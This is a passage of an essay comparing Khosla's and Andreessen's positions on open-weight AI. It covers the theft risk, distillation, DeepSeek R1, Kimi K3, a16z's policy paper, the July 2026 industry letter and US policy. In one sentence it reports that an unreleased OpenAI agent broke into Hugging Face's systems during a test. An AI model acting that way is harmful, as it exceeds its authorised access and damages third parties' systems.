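| Paid access | Customers whom the company accepts | Use it under the company's rules, without holding the weights | Yes, by closing the account |

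Khosla's best reply to the theft argument is that stolen models are hard to share. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, could not tell most colleagues where the American information came from, and many of them assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems. Such secrecy is harder to keep across an economy, where thousands of companies would have to use the stolen model without anyone tracing it. Khosla was mostly worried about economic power, and an open release would help China economically much more than a secret theft would.

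Andreessen's post is still somewhat persuasive on this point, because a successful theft would leave American startups and universities behind the Chinese state. How persuasive it is depends on how often theft succeeds, which outsiders don't know.

Paid access lets American companies and universities use a model while its developer keeps the weights. The developer can also refuse to serve whole countries. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their flagship models in mainland China. This control is imperfect because customers can train a competing model on the original's answers (distillation). Users also depend on a company that can raise its prices or cut them off. Still, paid access gives Khosla a way to spread many of the benefits without giving away the weights, and Andreessen's dilemma omits this option.

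### Does openness make AI more secure?

Andreessen argued to Cowen that publishing code lets more people look for flaws in it. He also said that hidden code tends to get out anyway, and a thief then has "a complete index of all the problems". Developers should therefore design a program to stay secure even when attackers can read it.

In encryption, the method is public and each user keeps a secret key, so an attacker can study the method for years and still fail to read a message. An open-weight model has no equivalent of the key, because anyone who downloads the weights has the whole model.

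The argument that many people will find the flaws in open-source software applies only partly to AI models, because outsiders can't read what Andreessen himself called "a giant matrix of numbers" and have to experiment on it. Having the weights helps them do this, since they can examine the model's inner workings and retrain it, which an ordinary paying customer usually can't do.

Flaws in an open model are harder to repair than flaws in open-source software. A security hole in an open-source web browser endangers its users, so they have good reason to install the fix. But someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack benefits from the flaw and will keep the flawed copy. A closed model's developer can replace the version that all its customers use.

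Andreessen's argument works best for people who need to trust the model they are using. A hospital or an army can run an open model on its own machines, test it at length and keep its data away from the supplier. The argument also applies to the ordinary software that stores and runs models, which a lab could publish while keeping the weights private. But Khosla objected that China would get a capable model. Fixing the model's flaws would only make it more useful to China.

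## Chinese open models and where the two men ended up

### The predictions of 2024

According to Konrad, Khosla argued in 2024 that America could keep its rivals behind by restricting access to its best models, even if it couldn't prevent every Chinese breakthrough.

LeCun had answered Khosla on X that May. He pointed out that Khosla stood to profit from closed AI, but he thought Khosla's main motive was a genuine fear of China. According to Benzinga's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Clashes With Early OpenAI Investor Vinod Khosla*, LeCun called that fear "misguided" because Chinese scientists and engineers were good enough to innovate on their own, and because the Chinese government was more worried about losing control of AI than democratic governments were. If LeCun meant that Beijing would hold its own companies back, the second reason now looks wrong.

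Khosla and LeCun could both have been right, since Chinese engineers might be inventive and still trail the Americans. It is harder to say how far behind they stayed, and how much of the American lead came from keeping model weights private.

### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab backed by a hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first prominent model of this kind, o1, four months earlier. R1 rivalled o1 on key benchmarks and was about 27 times cheaper, according to the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely.

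DeepSeek published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and let people read the model's reasoning (Sinofsky and Casado, 2025, *DeepSeek*). OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning. The reported training cost of $5.6 million alarmed investors most, although it excluded earlier research and the purchase of the chips. Nvidia, which makes most advanced AI chips, lost about $600 billion in market value on 27 January.

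OpenAI had already announced o3, o1's stronger successor, in December, so R1 did not put China ahead. But DeepSeek had come within months of the best American models without their weights, much as LeCun had predicted.

Fortune (2025) reported that Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Kowatek's *Tech leaders respond to the rapid rise of DeepSeek* also quotes him calling it "one of the most amazing and impressive breakthroughs I've ever seen" and "a profound gift to the world". He seems to have welcomed the free model while worrying that a rival had made it.

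The Sputnik comparison is odd coming from Andreessen, though. The Soviet satellite of 1957 frightened the American government into what his colleague Rampell (2025), in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, called "an expensive crash program". Less than a year before making the comparison, Andreessen had ridiculed the idea of running AI like a government project.

In another widely quoted post, Neal Khosla, Vinod's son, called DeepSeek a Chinese state "psyop" and accused the company of faking its low costs. He offered no evidence in the post.

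### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), so running it takes a data centre. It came first on a leaderboard for building web pages, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *China's Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3, Closing AI Gap with US Rivals* (2026).

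Moonshot had a commercial reason to publish K3's weights. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that within three days, demand had exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity and the company had stopped taking new subscribers. Once the weights were public, other companies could run K3 on their own machines, so the model could spread much further than Moonshot's own chips allowed. Khosla had treated a model's weights as an advantage that a company loses by publishing them, but publishing can be the better way to compete for a company short of chips.

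Khosla was literally right that China was playing catch-up, since K3 still trailed GPT-5.6 Sol. But Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap with America within "weeks". Khosla's ban never became law, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept the weights of their best models private anyway, which is most of what he wanted. Secrecy probably helped, since Moonshot could have had GPT-5.6 Sol the same day if OpenAI had published it, but it gave America only a narrow lead, not the lasting one that Khosla's talk of winning a race suggests.

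### How much did China take from America?

Chinese labs built partly on open American work. LeCun wrote on LinkedIn in January 2025 that DeepSeek had benefited from open research and open-source tools, including Meta's Llama. He was praising openness, since everyone could now build on DeepSeek's work. Khosla could cite the same fact as evidence that American openness helps China.

There was also a military example of what worried Khosla. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce that in China. The company replied that a single outdated model hardly mattered when China was investing so heavily in its own AI.

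The case shows that a licence can do little once the weights are public. It is weaker evidence for Khosla's ban, which would have let Meta publish the Llama model because it had only 13 billion parameters and was well short of the state of the art.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is a bigger problem for Khosla's policy because a lab can do it without the stronger model's weights. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of doing this as early as January 2025.

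In July 2026 the White House accused China of stealing from Anthropic, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*.

American labs also use distillation, often to make small, cheap models out of their own large ones. It isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models, so a Chinese lab could have broken its agreement with them even though the technique is common.

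Nobody outside the labs can say how much distillation helped China. If it helped a lot, that would fit Khosla's view that China depends on American work. But a law against publishing weights would not stop a lab from distilling a closed model, though closing accounts or checking customers' identities might.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, claimed that Moonshot had developed K3 on Nvidia chips in breach of American export controls. Thorbecke (2026) reported in *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* that neither company had publicly addressed the claim by late July. If Kratsios was right, better enforcement of the export controls might have slowed Moonshot more than any rule about American model weights.

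### Khosla after 2024

Khosla moved away from the atomic comparison within months of making it. In *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, a long 2024 essay, he called the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons "somewhat misplaced", because a bomb's destructive power is immediate and obvious while AI is a tool that people can design for particular purposes. He was arguing against people who fear extinction, not supporters of open source, but the passage is still hard to reconcile with his earlier use of the Manhattan Project as a reason for secrecy.

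He also wrote that "the cat is already out of the bag", an argument he had rejected when talking to Konrad about access to the best models. In the essay he meant that AI in general exists and that America must keep developing it, so the two statements conflict less than they seem to. He opposed aggressive regulation and thought treaties were pointless because no one could verify that a country was keeping to them.

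Khosla didn't discuss open weights in the essay, but two passages bear on them. He wanted the law to require features like "off switches" after suitable research, but a developer can't switch off a model that other people have downloaded. He also dismissed the fear that a few companies would control AI, arguing that cloud services and simple tools let almost anyone build with it. But a business that rents its AI through the cloud still depends on the company that supplies the model, and supporters of open weights object to that dependence.

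Khosla had not dropped the idea of a ban, since he told Joaquin in December 2024 that he had lobbied for one. After that he talked more about people than about model weights. In July 2025 he said that immigration policy was the biggest threat to America's competitiveness in AI because "talent drives everything" (Stiffler, 2025).

In March 2026 Khosla repeated that America was in a "techno-economic war" with China and said he "mostly" agreed with President Trump's approach to AI, despite disliking most of Trump's other policies (Gordon, 2026, *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president*). By then that approach included officially encouraging open weights. Khosla didn't name any exceptions in the remarks Gordon quoted, though "mostly" leaves room for one.

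When K3 appeared in July, he again blamed immigration policy for driving talent away, according to *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026). Visas are probably not the whole reason Moonshot's founder, Zhilin Yang, ended up running a company in Beijing. Yang, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, also had a job offer from Apple, according to *Moonshot AI's Zhilin Yang had job offer from Apple, former professor says* (Combs, 2026).

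Khosla doesn't appear to have said publicly since December 2024 whether he still wants to ban open frontier models, and there is no sign that he has changed his mind. But if America's lead depends mainly on attracting the best researchers, keeping weights secret matters less than he suggested in 2024.

Khosla partly got what he wanted. He had told Joaquin that he would prefer the Chinese to publish their research while the Americans kept theirs private, and by 2026 the best open models were Chinese and the best closed ones American. American companies benefited from the Chinese models. Gordon noted that Airbnb, for example, runs its customer-service chatbot on Alibaba's Qwen.

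The drawback is that companies in other countries can use the free Chinese models too. Khosla had said the race would decide who has influence in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America. A free model that is a few months old may be more attractive there than an expensive new one. His rule would let American companies compete there with their own open models, provided those models weren't state of the art. OpenAI published two such models in August 2025. But an American open model would have to be very close to the frontier to compete with K3, and it's unclear whether Khosla would allow that.

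### Andreessen and his firm

Andreessen did not change his mind about open weights either, but the rise of Chinese models gave him a stronger argument for them. In 2023 he had defended open source mostly on grounds of freedom and competition. In 2025 he warned that the whole world, including America, might end up running on Chinese software. In *Marc Andreessen: Who Runs the World's AI?*, a conversation his firm published in February 2026, he discussed how open source "complicates" the competition with China.

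a16z set out the argument in its policy paper of April 2026. By its account, 80% of developers who build with open-source AI tools use Chinese ones, and open Chinese models made up as much as 30% of all AI use in some weeks of 2025. The firm fears that China will supply the "default layer" on which everyone else builds, and with it the values that the models express.

a16z's main demand in the paper was "Ban the bans". It also warned against "bans in disguise", such as a law requiring developers to revoke licences when open-source licences don't allow that. It wanted the government to buy open-source AI, pay for research on it and give startups cheap computing power. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen had mainly asked the government not to interfere, so his side now wants more from Washington, even if its view of open weights hasn't changed.

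In 2023, Andreessen did not explain how America could let everyone download its models and still beat China. The paper gives a16z's answer, which is that America wins by having the most widely used open models. That may work if influence comes from supplying the models. It doesn't address Khosla's worry that a Chinese company or army could use the same model, and a16z would have to accept that drawback.

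Andreessen's cofounder, Ben Horowitz, addressed the dispute directly in an interview that month. In its summary of the interview, *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a16z claimed that President Biden's team had "played Manhattan Project with closed models" while Chinese developers took over open source, and blamed government policy for locking American innovation "behind walls".

That is unfair to Biden's officials. According to a16z's own policy paper, they studied open weights and decided not to restrict them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chose to keep their models closed. a16z argues in the paper that the threat of restrictions discouraged other companies from publishing theirs. This may be true, but it is a much less serious accusation, and the firm doesn't estimate how many releases the threat prevented.

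### The open letter of July 2026

K3 revived the idea of a ban, this time on Chinese models. The Trump administration was considering one at the request of American frontier labs, according to an Axios report that Sizov (2026) summarised for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that nearly 200 American startups had warned that a ban would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic.

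On 24 July a group of companies published a letter defending open weights in general. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Mistral and Microsoft. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter listed more than 270 organizations, including OpenAI and Google but not Khosla Ventures or Anthropic. Only organizations signed, so neither Khosla nor Andreessen did so personally, and the absence of Khosla's firm is weak evidence of what he thinks. But OpenAI, his most famous investment, had now signed a warning against "premature restrictions on open models".

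The signatories admitted that no one can recall published weights, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. A recent incident gave this argument some support. During a test, an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Thorbecke reported that Hugging Face said it had used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, in its response. This shows that open models can help defenders, though a closed model might have worked as well.

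The letter also defended distillation as a legitimate technique and asked for narrow legal remedies against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". This is a sensible distinction, but the signatories didn't say where they would draw the line.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a competing proposal on 27 July. He called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation, but not a blanket ban on open weights, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. China seems to have caught up partly through chips and distillation, neither of which Khosla's ban addresses.

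### American policy on open weights

The US government has so far been closer to Andreessen's position than to Khosla's. According to a16z, the Commerce Department concluded in July 2024 that officials should monitor open-weight models but not restrict them. The department considered what risks open models add beyond those of closed models, and found too little evidence to justify limits. It also left open weights out of its export rules in January 2025, judging that their benefits outweighed the risks for the time being. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further by including a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI.

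The question of how to handle Chinese open-weight models remains unsettled. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) pointed out that American regulators can't stop a Chinese lab from publishing a model. A ban could therefore bind only users within reach of American law. Sizov noted that Politico reported in July 2026 that the Commerce Department would not impose one soon. In early August, the administration was close to announcing a voluntary process for reviewing the most advanced systems.
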